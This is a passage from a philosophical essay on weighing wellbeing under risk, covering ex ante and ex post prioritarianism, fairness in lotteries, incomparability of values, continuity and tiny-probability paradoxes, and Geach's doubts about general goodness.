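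*On Fairness and Claims* (2012) challenges the step from claims to harm. If fairness is the proportional satisfaction of claims, nobody can have a claim to fair treatment itself, so treating people unfairly doesn't wrong them. Suppose a divorced father takes his older daughter to the zoo but not his younger one. The younger daughter seems to have a complaint that the girl next door, who also stays at home, does not. One explanation is that the daughter has a claim to be treated fairly, but Broome's theory doesn't allow that claim. The objection weakens Broome's argument, which relied on the duty being owed to the person who suffers, but it doesn't prove that unfairness is harmless, since things can be bad for us without wronging us.

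Fuller descriptions of the outcomes don't obviously settle every version of Diamond's case. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two doctors is on duty. One would give the kidney to Ann out of favouritism, and the other would give it to Bob for the same reason. Each patient has a half chance, but neither doctor treats the two fairly. If the chance is what matters, this arrangement is better than having Ann's doctor on duty for certain, and Diamond's problem returns unless Bob's half chance changes the outcome in which he loses. If impartial treatment is what matters, the two arrangements may be equally unfair, and coherence gives the right answer. Broome's theory implies neither answer without an account of which chances count as a substitute for satisfying a claim.

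## The ex post view: judging equality by final outcomes

Diamond gave up Harsanyi's premise that general betterness is coherent. Other critics who care about equality keep that premise and give up the principle of personal good instead. They think how good a prospect is depends only on the outcomes it might lead to, so they first judge how good each final distribution is and then weight those judgements by probability. This order makes their view *ex post*.

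The alternative to the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is a certain (4, 4), where the numbers are amounts of wellbeing. Broome uses the name *Bernoulli's hypothesis* for the assumption that a prospect is exactly as good for a person as the expectation of her wellbeing, because Daniel Bernoulli seems to have made it in 1738. Under this assumption, the toss is worth 5 to each person, which is better than a certain 4. But ex post prioritarians apply a function $f$, such as the square root, to each person's final wellbeing and add the results. Both possible outcomes of the toss score about 3.16, and (4, 4) scores 2 + 2 = 4. So they judge the certain outcome better overall, although it is the worse prospect for both people.

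In general, an ex post prioritarian values a prospect $X$ at

$$V(X) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_i f\big(v_i(X,s)\big).$$

The ex ante formula averages a person's wellbeing over the possible states and then applies $f$, whereas the ex post formula applies $f$ to the person's wellbeing in each state before averaging. It assigns each outcome a number and ranks prospects by the expectation of that number, so general betterness satisfies all the axioms, including independence. The doctor with one kidney also has no reason to keep tossing the coin, because another toss is exactly as good as honouring the last one.

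### Why inequality aversion forces a choice

The conflict with the principle of personal good does not depend on the square root. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives a short proof. It assumes only that moving wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one improves an outcome if the total stays the same and the gap between them shrinks. The proof compares a coin toss between (80, 20) and (20, 80) with getting (50, 50) for certain.

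1. Each person has an expected wellbeing of 50 either way, so by the principle of personal good the two prospects are equally good.
2. Moving 30 units from the better-off person to the other turns (80, 20) into (50, 50), so (50, 50) is better than either result of the toss.
3. The certain outcome is therefore better however the coin lands, so it is the better prospect.

Steps 1 and 3 contradict each other. Step 3 needs only the weak principle that a prospect is better if its outcome is better in every state, so giving up independence doesn't remove the conflict. Egalitarians and prioritarians both face it because they accept step 2. Utilitarians avoid it because they think (80, 20) is exactly as good as (50, 50).

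The conflict also remains if the certain outcome is a little worse. On the square-root formula, (80, 20) is exactly as good as 45 each, so a certain 46 each is better overall than the toss, although it lowers both people's expected wellbeing by 4.

Someone who rejects Bernoulli's hypothesis can avoid this conflict. If a person's utility is the square root of her wellbeing, as in the earlier example, the toss is worth only a certain 2.5 to each person, so a certain 4 is better for each of them as well as better overall. The ex post formula then satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and is the version of his theorem that Broome presents as an argument for prioritarianism. The conflict disappears only if the function that measures the badness of risk for a person is the same as $f$. The ex post view is therefore a separate position only for people who think that the badness of risk to a person's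 wellbeing doesn't match the badness of inequality.

### The Pareto principle for outcomes and for prospects

Ex post prioritarians accept the ex post Pareto principle, that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. They reject only the ex ante version, which applies the same idea to prospects. They can accept the ex post principle because $f$ is strictly increasing, so raising one person's wellbeing without lowering anyone else's always raises the score.

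Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, argues that the two versions only look alike, so someone could accept one without the other. He compares giving each of three people 50 for certain with a prospect that gives one of them 70, another 50 and the third 30, where each person is equally likely to get each amount. Each person's expected amount is 50 in both prospects, so the ex ante principle implies that the two are equally good. But in the second, someone is certain to lose 20 and someone else is certain to gain 20. If the loss outweighs the gain when we know who will lose and who will gain, Adler sees no reason why it shouldn't when we don't know.

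People's interests don't conflict when one outcome is better for some of them and worse for nobody. But their interests may conflict in every state even when a prospect is better for everyone in expectation, and the expectations don't show this conflict. The ex ante principle is most attractive if we imagine each person consenting to the risk, but someone who consents to a prospect hasn't consented to being the one who loses.

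### Deciding as you would with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, turn this thought into an argument about rationality. Adam and Bill are ten years old and will soon go blind without treatment. A stranger, Teresa, can produce one of two medicines and must give the same one to both boys. The first leaves both with a considerable impairment: even with glasses, they could not recognise a friend across the street. The second leaves one boy with excellent sight and the other with a severe impairment, able to make out only basic shapes at a short distance. Each boy has an even chance of getting excellent sight from the second medicine.

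Excellent sight has a value of 1, the considerable impairment 0.8 and the severe one 0.65. These are expectational utilities, based on what a rational guardian would prefer for the boy's own sake. The second medicine gives each boy an expectation of 0.825, so by definition it is the better prospect for him. Rejecting Bernoulli's hypothesis makes no difference here, because these utilities already include the badness of risk.

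Teresa cares about equality. If she knew whether Adam or Bill would be the lucky one, she would choose the first medicine in either case, although the second gives a larger total (1 + 0.65 rather than 0.8 + 0.8). She doesn't know which of them it will be. But according to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle, if you know you would rightly rank two options in a certain way whatever the facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now.

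The agreement of both boys' guardians does little to justify the second medicine, since they would agree only because they don't know what will happen. If Teresa knew that Adam would get excellent sight and the guardians didn't, she could hardly justify the second medicine to Bill by saying that his guardian had thought it a good bet. That defence would also fail if she could easily have found out and hadn't bothered. In the actual case she can't find out, but she can work out that if both guardians were fully informed, one would object and she would side with him.

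Fleurbaey (2009) gives a larger example in *Assessing risky social situations*. Suppose climate change will either benefit the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse, and either outcome will leave a much worse distribution of wellbeing than an unchanged climate would. If everyone's expected wellbeing stays the same, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless while being certain that it will make the distribution worse.

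The principle needs to be applied with some care when ignorance itself matters. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine someone choosing between going for a run and watching the Oxford–Cambridge boat race, which she will enjoy only if she doesn't know who will win. Whoever wins, she should compare the run with watching the race in suspense, because that is what would actually happen if she watched. If a fair chance is part of the outcome, as Broome thinks, the principle also allows tossing a coin to decide who gets the kidney.

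The argument assumes that Teresa is right to prefer 0.8 for each boy to 1 for one and 0.65 for the other when the outcomes are certain. A utilitarian denies this, and can accept both the full-information principle and the principle of personal good. So the argument alone does not undermine the additive view. It works much better against the ex ante prioritarian, who shares Teresa's ranking of outcomes but chooses a prospect that she knows will lead to the worse outcome by her own ranking.

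### One patient with two possible futures

The full-information argument has no force when only one person's interests are at stake, because usually no option is best for her in every state. Ex post prioritarians apply $f$ in those cases too, and Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve criticized prioritarianism for this in 2009. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's numerical version of their objection, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and doctors must treat her before they know which.

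| | If the impairment is severe | If it is slight | Expected wellbeing | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| Treat for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.29 |

Treating her for the slight impairment gives her the better prospect and affects nobody else, but the ex post formula ranks the other treatment higher. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that doing what is best for her is justified.

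Suppose that two people are ill. Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and the doctors can treat only one of them. The amounts of wellbeing are the same as in the table, so the formula must favour treating the severe impairment here if and only if it does so for Anandi. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the cases differ. Bernard can complain that, if the doctors treat Chimwala, he is left worse off than her for the sake of her larger benefit, but Anandi's case involves no one else. They argue that prioritarians, by treating the two cases alike, ignore that people are separate.

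Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts the result about Anandi. According to Broome, he distinguishes weighing her possible gains and losses to find what is better *for her* from weighing them to find what is better overall, and he thinks only the second should match how we weigh gains and losses between people. Other prioritarians defend this view with the case of Friedrich, who might turn out badly off or well off and would get the same benefit of 5 units either way. They say the benefit is morally more urgent in the future where he is badly off. That is plausible as a comparison of the two futures, but harder to accept as a reason to give someone a worse prospect, because the extra urgency can't come from that person's own good, which is already counted in the expectation, or from anyone else's.

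Another reply is to apply $f$ only when people's interests conflict. Anandi would then get the treatment that is better for her. But suppose this treatment also leaves Bernard a thousandth of a unit worse off. Their interests now conflict, so $f$ applies, and this tiny effect on Bernard reverses the ranking of Anandi's treatments.

Derek Parfit proposed a principle that includes both ex ante and ex post prioritarianism. The simplest way to combine them is to average their scores. With square roots, the average gives the answers that Otsuka and Voorhoeve want in the cases above. It favours the treatment for the slight impairment for Anandi, by 2.37 to 2.33, and the treatment for the severe one when Bernard and Chimwala are both ill. It also ranks a certain (4, 4) above the toss for 10, by 4 to 3.82, which breaks the principle of personal good. The average breaks the other principle too. A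 toss between (100, 4) and (4, 100) averages 13.2, which beats the 12.6 of a certain (40, 40), although (40, 40) is better than either result of the toss. Fleurbaey makes this complaint about mixtures of ex ante and ex post criteria, which he thinks combine the drawbacks of both.

Broome complains that Otsuka and Voorhoeve deny the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem but never say which premise they reject. The principle of personal good is the only premise they don't state outright, but Broome thinks they assume it. They accept that if two prospects are equally good for everyone except one person, the one that is better for that person is better overall, and the principle follows from this in a few steps. The toss for 10 is as good for each person as a certain 5, so by the principle it is as good overall as (5, 5). That is better than (5, 4), which is better than (4, 4), because each step is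 worse for one person and changes nothing for the other. So the toss is better than (4, 4), as Harsanyi's theorem implies, which restores the parallel between one life and many.

They could escape by limiting the assumption to cases in which everyone else is *unaffected*, excluding those in which everyone else merely has an equally good prospect. The first step would then fail. Voorhoeve's paper with Fleurbaey takes this approach, since it explicitly rejects the principle of personal good for prospects that are certain to end in a worse distribution.

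### Following expectations when everyone shares a fate

Fleurbaey worked out a theory that fits these judgements. He objects to the ex post prioritarian formula because it overrides people's prospects even when there is no inequality. Suppose everyone faces the same coin toss, so that all will have 90 or all will have 10. Under the square-root formula, this is exactly as good as everyone having 40 for certain, though everyone's expectation is 50. Neither outcome is unequal, so a dislike of inequality can't explain the difference.

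Some egalitarian formulas err in the opposite direction. If we value an outcome for two people at the product of their wellbeing, the same toss has an expected value of 4,100, while giving each person 64 for certain is worth 4,096. The formula therefore ranks the toss higher, even though it is worse for both people.

Fleurbaey starts with three requirements. A prospect must not rank higher than another if its outcome is worse in every state. Among prospects in which everyone is equally well off in every state, one with higher expected wellbeing for everyone is better. And if there is no risk, what is better for everyone is better. He proves that these requirements determine how to rank almost all prospects. He replaces the distribution in each state with its *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it. This doesn't change the value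 of any outcome, so it can't change the value of the prospect. Everyone is now equally well off in every state, so by the second requirement, the better prospect is the one with the higher expected equivalent.

If we average the square roots of people's wellbeing and square the result, (10, 0) is equivalent to 2.5 each, so the toss is worth 2.5 and the certain (4, 4) is worth 4. For Anandi alone, the equivalent is her own wellbeing, so she gets the treatment with the higher expected wellbeing. When Bernard and Chimwala are ill, treating the severe impairment is worth 5.4 and treating the slight one 5.2. The theory therefore favours equality when outcomes differ between people and otherwise maximises expected wellbeing.

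Adler doubts the second requirement. Suppose a gamble gives everyone a wellbeing of 41,000 with a probability of one in a thousand and 10 otherwise, and the alternative is a certain 50 each. Everyone's expectation is higher with the gamble, so under this requirement it must rank higher, although it is 99.9% likely to leave everybody worse off. This strange result seems to count against Bernoulli's hypothesis more than against following people's prospects, because few of us would accept that such a gamble is better *for a person*.

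His main objection is that one group's contribution now depends on the rest. Suppose Ava and Barry each have an even chance of 25 or 81. If they will share the same outcome, the prospect is worth 53, but if one will do well exactly when the other does badly, it is worth 49. Ex post prioritarians are indifferent between the two, because each person faces the same risk in both. Someone who dislikes inequality may welcome the difference. But an analyst who uses Fleurbaey's formula has to know how everyone's outcomes are correlated, and has to include people whom the decision can't affect, even the dead. Fleurbaey acknowledges this practical drawback.

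Adler also tries to use the full-information argument against the theory. He describes a choice between two policies that affect Charles and Deb but not Ernie. Fleurbaey's formula favours one policy if Ernie is well off and the other if he is badly off. A fully informed adviser who ranks outcomes as a prioritarian does would never let Ernie's level affect the ranking, so Adler concludes that we shouldn't either. This needs a stronger principle than the case of Adam and Bill did. Teresa knew which medicine her informed self would choose, whereas here we know only that Ernie's level would never affect the adviser's ranking, and it can be sensible to depart from a pattern like that. In an example due to Frank Jackson, a doctor has one drug that will partly relieve a patient and two others, one that would cure him and one that would kill him, but she can't tell those two apart. She should prescribe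 the first drug, even though she knows that a fully informed adviser would never recommend it.

### Chances and shares in practice

Public bodies face such choices. In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force judged that the expected harms of routine mammograms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for a woman in her forties, and recommended against them. As Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe it, routine screening would have been a slightly worse prospect for every woman, but it would have helped those who had undiagnosed cancer and would otherwise have been among the worst off. The Task Force followed the ex ante principle. The mammogram case also involves each woman's freedom to choose and her doctor's duty to her, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve built their argument on a stranger and two children instead.

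A concern for the worst off can also apply to people's chances of survival. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, describe a planner who ranks allocations of ventilators by patients' probabilities of survival and gives more weight to the lowest probability in normal times than in a crisis. Crisis rules tend to prioritise saving the most lives, as New York's ventilator guidelines do. Suppose two patients have chances of 20% and 40%, and a ventilator would double either patient's chance. Giving it to the frailer patient makes both chances 40%, and giving it to the stronger one makes them 20% and 80%. A planner who maximises the lowest chance gives it to the frailer patient. If survival would be worth the same to both, an ex post prioritarian gives it to the stronger one, because the expected number of survivors is then 1 instead of 0.8. On her view, a patient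 who dies is no worse off for having had a lower chance of survival.

Experiments on giving suggest that people care about both final shares and chances. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2013), in *Dictating the Risk*, used versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to pass to another. In some versions, the giver passed on a chance of a prize instead of a certain sum. Neither concern alone could explain what people gave. Those who gave more in the ordinary game were more likely to equalise chances in the risky ones, but people generally gave less when the recipient faced a risk. The givers were also deciding how much to keep for themselves, so their choices are weak evidence of what they thought was better overall, and even weaker evidence of what *is* better.

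## The view that betterness is not a complete and continuous ordering

Critics who judge equality by final outcomes still give each outcome a number and rank prospects by the expected value of that number. They can do this only if betterness puts all prospects in a single order, without circles or gaps, and if no good is infinitely more valuable than another. Some philosophers deny that betterness orders prospects this way. Broome himself listed the place of incommensurable values, which nobody can weigh precisely against each other, among the questions that *Weighing Goods* left unanswered.

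### From a year of agony to a mild ache

Temkin's three cars illustrate how comparisons might form a circle, but he and Stuart Rachels have also given cases that are harder to dismiss. Suppose people could live as long as we like. Ten years of pain very slightly milder than agony seem worse than one year of agony, and a hundred years of pain slightly milder than that seem worse still. If we keep going, we reach a mild ache that lasts for an unimaginably long time. Each step seems to make things worse, so if "worse than" is transitive, the ache is worse than the year of agony. Rachels and Temkin find that unbelievable and conclude that betterness is not transitive.

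Broome's reply, that "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic, has since gained some linguistic support. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, borrow the invented word "glof". If someone tells you that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, you know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. One apparent exception is "more westerly", which can with some effort be used so that Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York than Istanbul, and Istanbul than Tokyo. Dorr and colleagues don't count this as a real comparative, because its meaning doesn't come from combining "westerly" with the ordinary meaning of "more". Temkin could answer that "better, all things considered" is another exception. Dorr and colleagues accept that his denial of transitivity is a substantive position, but they find the case for transitivity far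 more convincing than the alleged counterexamples.

If they are right, some step in the chain of pains does not make things worse. For example, let the badness of a pain be its intensity multiplied by $t/(t+1)$, where $t$ is its length in years. A year at intensity 100 then has a badness of 50, ten years at 99 a badness of 90, and a hundred years at 98 a badness of about 97.0. But a thousand years at 97 has a badness of about 96.9, so the third step makes things slightly better. An ache of intensity 1 never reaches a badness of 1, however long it lasts.

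The formula is arbitrary, but it shows that you can rank the ache as less bad than the agony without making the ranking circular. You then have to believe that, at some point, making a pain ten times longer and barely milder does not make it worse. Anyone who keeps transitivity has to accept either this or the conclusion that a mild ache could be worse than a year of agony, and both are hard to believe.

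Giving up transitivity has much more serious consequences. "Greater than" is transitive for numbers, so no utility function can represent a betterness relation that isn't transitive. The additive view then cannot be stated even for one person, and neither can the prioritarian formulas. If the ache is better than the agony, and not just no worse, then every pain in the chain is worse than some other, and there is no least bad one to choose.

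### The clarinetist and the lawyer

Completeness is easier to doubt. A career as a clarinetist and a career as a lawyer are each better in some ways, and many people would say that neither is better overall. If the two careers were equally good, adding ten dollars to the clarinetist's salary would make the music career better than it was, and therefore better than the legal career. But ten dollars doesn't seem enough to settle the question. If it isn't, the original careers weren't equally good, and if neither was better, completeness is false.

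This is the *small-improvement argument*. Ronald de Sousa used it in 1974 to argue that preferences can be incomplete, and Joseph Raz later applied it to value. It relies on transitivity, so someone who agrees with Temkin that betterness can go in circles can't use it.

The weak point is the first judgement, because people who say that neither career is better may only mean that they can't tell which is. An extra ten dollars would not help them tell, just as adding a grain of sand to one of two heaps doesn't help you tell which is heavier. If a much larger improvement still didn't settle which career is better, that would be better evidence that the ordering is incomplete. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines variations of this kind.

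Ruth Chang accepts the example but argues, in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), that nothing of value is incomparable, because there are more ways of comparing things than philosophers usually suppose. She later called the relation between two such careers *parity*. Careers on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equally good. Parity still violates completeness, which requires one of the two careers to be at least as good as the other. Dorr and colleagues therefore treat Chang as a defender of incomparability, even though she rejects the label.

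### Gaps or vagueness

Broome thinks that apparent incomparability is vagueness. Imagine a row of music careers that differ only in salary, from miserable to lavish, and compare each with the same legal career. The music careers at the bottom are worse than the legal career, those at the top are better, and in a zone in the middle neither answer seems right. Suppose that the careers in this zone are truly incomparable with the legal career. It is hard to believe that the zone ends at an exact salary, so its upper edge must be vague. For a music career at that edge, it is false that the legal career is better, but not quite false that the music career is better. Broome's *collapsing principle* implies that in such a case the music career is better. It is then above the zone, which contradicts the claim that the edge is vague. Broome concludes that in the zone it is vague which career is better,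 just as it can be vague which of two men is balder, and that the careers there are not incomparable.

Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample to Broome's principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is now vague whether the crown is part of the statue. The statue is certainly no lighter than the original bronze, and it isn't quite false that it is heavier, so by the principle it is heavier. The original bronze and the crown together are certainly no lighter than the statue, and it isn't quite false that they are heavier, so they are heavier too. The statue must then include some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd. Broome may still be right that the careers are a case of vagueness, but he needs another argument.

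Dorr and colleagues argue against incomparability. Suppose that a good career is always better than one that is not good. Then two incomparable careers must both be good or both fail to be good. Now take the row of music careers again, with each paying ten dollars more than the last. If the small-improvement argument is right, any two neighbours in the row have some legal career that is incomparable with both of them, so either both neighbours are good or neither is. Repeating this along the row implies that all the careers are good or none are. But some careers are good and others aren't, so one of the assumptions must be false, and Dorr and colleagues reject incomparability. They think that the apparent gaps are borderline cases, so they agree with Broome's conclusion.

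*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to this argument. One natural way to resist it is to question the assumption that a good career is always better than one that is not good. If a good career is one that is better than some middling standard, a career might fail to be good because it is incomparable with the standard, not because it is equal or worse. A good career need not be better than a career of this kind. The assumption is safe only if every career is comparable with the standard, which the two sides dispute.

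Ordinary speech is harder to explain away for someone who thinks betterness has gaps. If you hear that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, you will conclude that Kyle's is better. That inference is a mistake if the papers could be incomparable, yet people make it about papers, dancing and almost anything else. This seems to me good evidence that completeness is part of the meaning of "better". But accepting completeness doesn't settle which of two careers is better. If that is vague, there are many equally acceptable ways of making "better" precise, each with its own complete ranking and so its own utility function.

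### Two scales for one knee

Both sides can therefore replace the single utility function with a set of functions. On the view that betterness is incomplete, one prospect is at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set.

Suppose that two scales are acceptable for the patient with the damaged knee. Both put losing the leg at 0 and full recovery at 1. The first puts the stiff knee at 0.6 and the second puts it at 0.8, so its value is the pair (0.6, 0.8). An operation with a 70% chance of full recovery and a 30% chance of losing the leg has the value (0.7, 0.7). It is better than the stiff knee on the first scale and worse on the second, so neither is at least as good as the other. Raising the chance of recovery to 71% improves the operation, but still neither is at least as good as the other, which is the pattern in the small-improvement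 argument. With an 85% chance, the operation is better on both scales and so better for her.

This approach also breaks the continuity axiom. An operation with an 80% chance of recovery has the value (0.8, 0.8). It is better than the stiff knee because it is higher on one scale and equal on the other. But any further chance of losing the leg, however small, lowers the second number below 0.8, and the operation is no longer better. Continuity requires the operation to remain better if the added chance is small enough. McCarthy and colleagues warn that, without completeness, continuity is a more problematic assumption than it appears.

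They use lists of numbers, or *vectors*, to represent failures of completeness and continuity together. In one of their examples, each bundle of fame, love and money gets three numbers. The first gives fame twice the weight of love, the second gives love twice the weight of fame, and the third is the amount of money. One bundle ranks at least as high as another if it is at least as high on both of the first two numbers, and money matters only when both are tied. A unit of fame and a unit of love are then incomparable, though two units of either are better than one of the other. No amount of money makes up for the slightest loss of fame or love.

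### Adding up without a single scale

The additive view survives these changes better than one might expect, because the sum that McCarthy and colleagues derived for finite populations depends on independence but not on completeness or continuity. Their proof keeps the principle of personal good and adds a condition for incomparability. In the simplest form of this condition, two prospects are incomparable overall if they are incomparable for Ann and equally good for everyone else. The terms in the sum are vectors, and Harsanyi's theorem is the special case in which each vector is a single number.

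Suppose Ann has the stiff knee and the scales for Ann and Bob are comparable. Giving her the 70% operation changes her good by +0.1 on one scale and −0.1 on the other. If the same decision also gives Bob a benefit of 0.2 on both scales, the total change is +0.3 and +0.1, so it makes things better overall. If Bob's benefit is only 0.05, the total change is +0.15 and −0.05, so the result is incomparable with leaving things as they were. Incomparability in one person's good can therefore make two outcomes incomparable overall, even when one of them is slightly better for someone else.

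If betterness is incomplete, the principle of personal good must say that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and *at least as good* for everyone. People often state it more loosely, requiring only that the prospect be better for someone and worse for no one. Suppose Ann is due to have an operation with a 79% chance of success. Leaving her with the stiff knee instead is not worse for her, since the two are incomparable, so if it also benefits Bob very slightly, the loose version implies that it is better overall. Replacing the stiff knee with an operation that has a 61% chance of success is not worse for her either, so with another tiny benefit to Bob, that is better still. By transitivity, the loose version implies that we should cut Ann's chance of recovery from 79% to 61% for the sake of two tiny benefits to Bob.

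Economists have tried to go further and make society's set of utility functions reflect all its members' doubts. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed in 2015 that if society respects unanimous rankings, each of its utility functions must be a weighted sum of one function from each person's set. But society's set may leave out some of these combinations. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, rule this out by adding the principle that if nobody ranks one prospect at least as high as another, society must not do so either. They prove that, given a mild assumption, every combination of people's functions must then appear in society's set.

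Their subject is preference, and the principle is less attractive for goodness. Suppose that either Ann keeps a stiff knee and Bob gets the 70% operation, or the other way round. The two arrangements are incomparable for each of them, so the principle implies that neither is at least as good overall. But the arrangements differ only in who gets which, so they are equally good if Ann and Bob matter equally. Both total 1.3 on the first scale and 1.5 on the second. The principle conflicts with this because it also requires us to judge Ann's knee on one scale and Bob's on the other. That makes sense if the scales reflect two people's uncertain tastes, but not if they reflect uncertainty about how bad a stiff knee is for anyone.

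Goodness can therefore still be additive if betterness is incomplete, but the additive view will leave some comparisons unsettled. A surgeon who asks which treatment is better overall, for example, will sometimes get no answer or, if Broome is right, a vague one.

### Risking a great good for a small one

Continuity can fail even when the ranking is complete. The most natural reason to deny it is that some goods seem to be of a higher kind, so that no sum of money could make up for the loss of a friend. But continuity is about chances, and if friendship were infinitely more valuable than money, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing a friend would outweigh any sum. Almost everything we do slightly changes the chance of some great loss, so money would hardly ever affect what is better for us. People cross busy roads to buy cheaper groceries, and it is hard to believe that this is always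 worse for them than staying at home. Continuity still allows a friend to be worth more than any amount of money, if the value of money has an upper limit below the value of a friend.

Even if betterness is continuous, a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a modest good that is certain. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Every trade seems good, since it multiplies your reward by ten and lowers your chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years with less than a one in $10^{21}$ chance of working, and you die that night.

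The argument has the same structure as the chain of pains, with probability in place of intensity. If betterness is transitive, a theory must be either *reckless* or *timid*. On a reckless theory, for any sure good and any chance, however tiny, there is some finite good so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the sure good. On a timid theory, there is some good for which no increase in size can make up for even a slight fall in probability.

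Whether expected utility theory is reckless depends on whether utility has an upper limit. A one-in-a-million chance of a prize is better than a sure good if the prize is worth more than a million times as much, and if utility has no limit, there is always such a prize. Buchak's theory doesn't avoid the problem. If chances are squared, the prize must be worth more than a trillion times as much, but such a prize also exists if utility has no limit. Caution alone avoids recklessness only if it ignores small chances almost completely. Beckstead and Thomas formulate a view of this kind, on which the extreme results of a gamble serve only to break ties. It implies, strangely, that creating $10^{80}$ good lives with a chance just below the cut-off is no better than creating one with a chance just above it.

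### What timid and reckless theories cost

Timid theories have trouble with cases in which very little is at risk. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of working, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. We change it so that, if it works, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. That is clearly better. We then change those numbers to 100,000 and 998, and so on. After a thousand changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving $10^{1003}$ people and otherwise saves nobody. Each change loses at most one life, in an unlikely case, so by transitivity the last plan is better than the original. But a timid theory may imply that it isn't, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

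An additive theorist has a further reason to avoid a limit on general good. Suppose we add up everyone's good to get a total $T$, and give each outcome a general utility of $T/(T+100)$, which can never reach 1. Ann can have 100 for certain or an even chance of 0 and 220, and nobody else is affected. The gamble is better for her, since its expectation is 110. If the others' good adds up to zero, the certain 100 has a general utility of 0.5 and the gamble about 0.34, so the gamble is worse overall, which violates the principle of personal good. If the others' good adds up to a million, the gamble is better overall. So on this formula, whether Ann should get the gamble depends on how much good there is in places she will never affect. Beckstead and Thomas make the general point with lives in distant galaxies.

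With a fixed population, we can avoid this by limiting each person's good instead of the total. The general ranking is then still given by a sum, which is also limited. But the sum's limit grows with the population, so the view becomes reckless about benefits to ever larger numbers of people.

The intuition against recklessness may be partly unreliable, because people find enormous numbers hard to grasp and would be right to suspect a trick in any real version of the devil's offer. But recklessness also causes problems that don't depend on intuitions about large numbers. The St Petersburg gamble gives you a utility of 2 with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expectation, so the gamble is better than any finite prize. Whatever you win, you would do better to swap it for a fresh ticket, even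 though a fresh ticket is no better than the one you had. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected utility, must violate one of two principles. The first is that a prospect is better than another if it is better than each of the other's possible outcomes. The second is that a prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome would be at least as good whatever happened.

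On a reckless theory, a tiny chance of a large enough finite good is better than any given finite good for certain. The same chance of an infinite good is at least as good as that. So any chance of eternal happiness, however small, is better than any finite good for certain, which violates continuity. Someone who thinks that value has no upper limit and that betterness is coherent therefore has to deny that any outcome is infinitely good.

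Zachary Goodsell (2021) used a St Petersburg case to argue against anteriority, the principle that two options are equally good if each person faces the same prospect in both. Such a conflict can arise with only two people. Let $S$ be the result of a St Petersburg gamble, and toss a separate fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Ann gets $S$, Bob gets $S$ | Ann gets $S$, Bob gets $S$ |
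| Split | Ann gets 2, Bob gets $2S$ | Ann gets $2S$, Bob gets 2 |

In the split option, each person has a half chance of 2, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on, as in the shared option. By the principle of personal good, the two options are equally good. But the total is $2S$ in the shared option and $2S + 2$ in the split option, so on the additive view the split option has a better outcome whatever happens.

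This example does not affect Harsanyi's theorem if every prospect has a finite number of possible outcomes, as in the standard version of expected utility theory. Additive theorists who want to rank every prospect must put a limit on how good a life can be, or give up either the principle of personal good or the principle that a prospect is better if its outcome is better whatever happens.

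## The view that there is no general betterness

Critics who think that betterness has gaps or cycles still accept that some outcomes are better than others overall. Peter Geach, Judith Jarvis Thomson, Philippa Foot and John Taurek doubted even that. If they are right, there may be facts about what is better for Ann or for Bob, but there is no general good for them to add up to, so the left-hand side of Harsanyi's formula stands for nothing.

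### Good knives and good events

Geach distinguished two kinds of adjective in *Good and Evil* (1956). A red book is a book and is red. But we can't say that a big flea is a flea and is big, because a flea is an animal, and the big flea would then be a big animal. "Red" is *predicative*, and "big" is *attributive*, meaning that it depends on the noun it goes with. Geach thought that "good" works like "big". If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, the two of you can work out that it is a red car. You couldn't find out this way that it is a good car, because you can't tell that it is good before you know what it is.

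His argument against good and bad events has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Nothing is simply good. A thing can only be a good so-and-so, such as a good knife, and the noun supplies the standard.
2. "Event" is too empty a word to supply a standard.
3. So it makes no sense to ask whether an event was good or bad.

Geach's example is Caesar's murder, which was bad for Caesar as a living creature but suited his wish to be worshipped as a god. His murderers also acted well or badly in killing him. Geach thought there was no further question of whether the murder was a good event. "Outcome" seems as empty as "event", so the argument would leave a utility function for general betterness with nothing to represent.

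But a utility function only needs a comparative, and a comparative like "bigger than" doesn't need a noun the way "big" does. A small elephant is bigger than a big flea. Broome holds that goodness reduces to betterness, so he can take "better than" as basic and never use "good" on its own. This answers Geach's point about grammar but not his second premise. "Bigger" always compares size, but a defender of general betterness still has to say what makes one outcome better than another.

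### Good in some way

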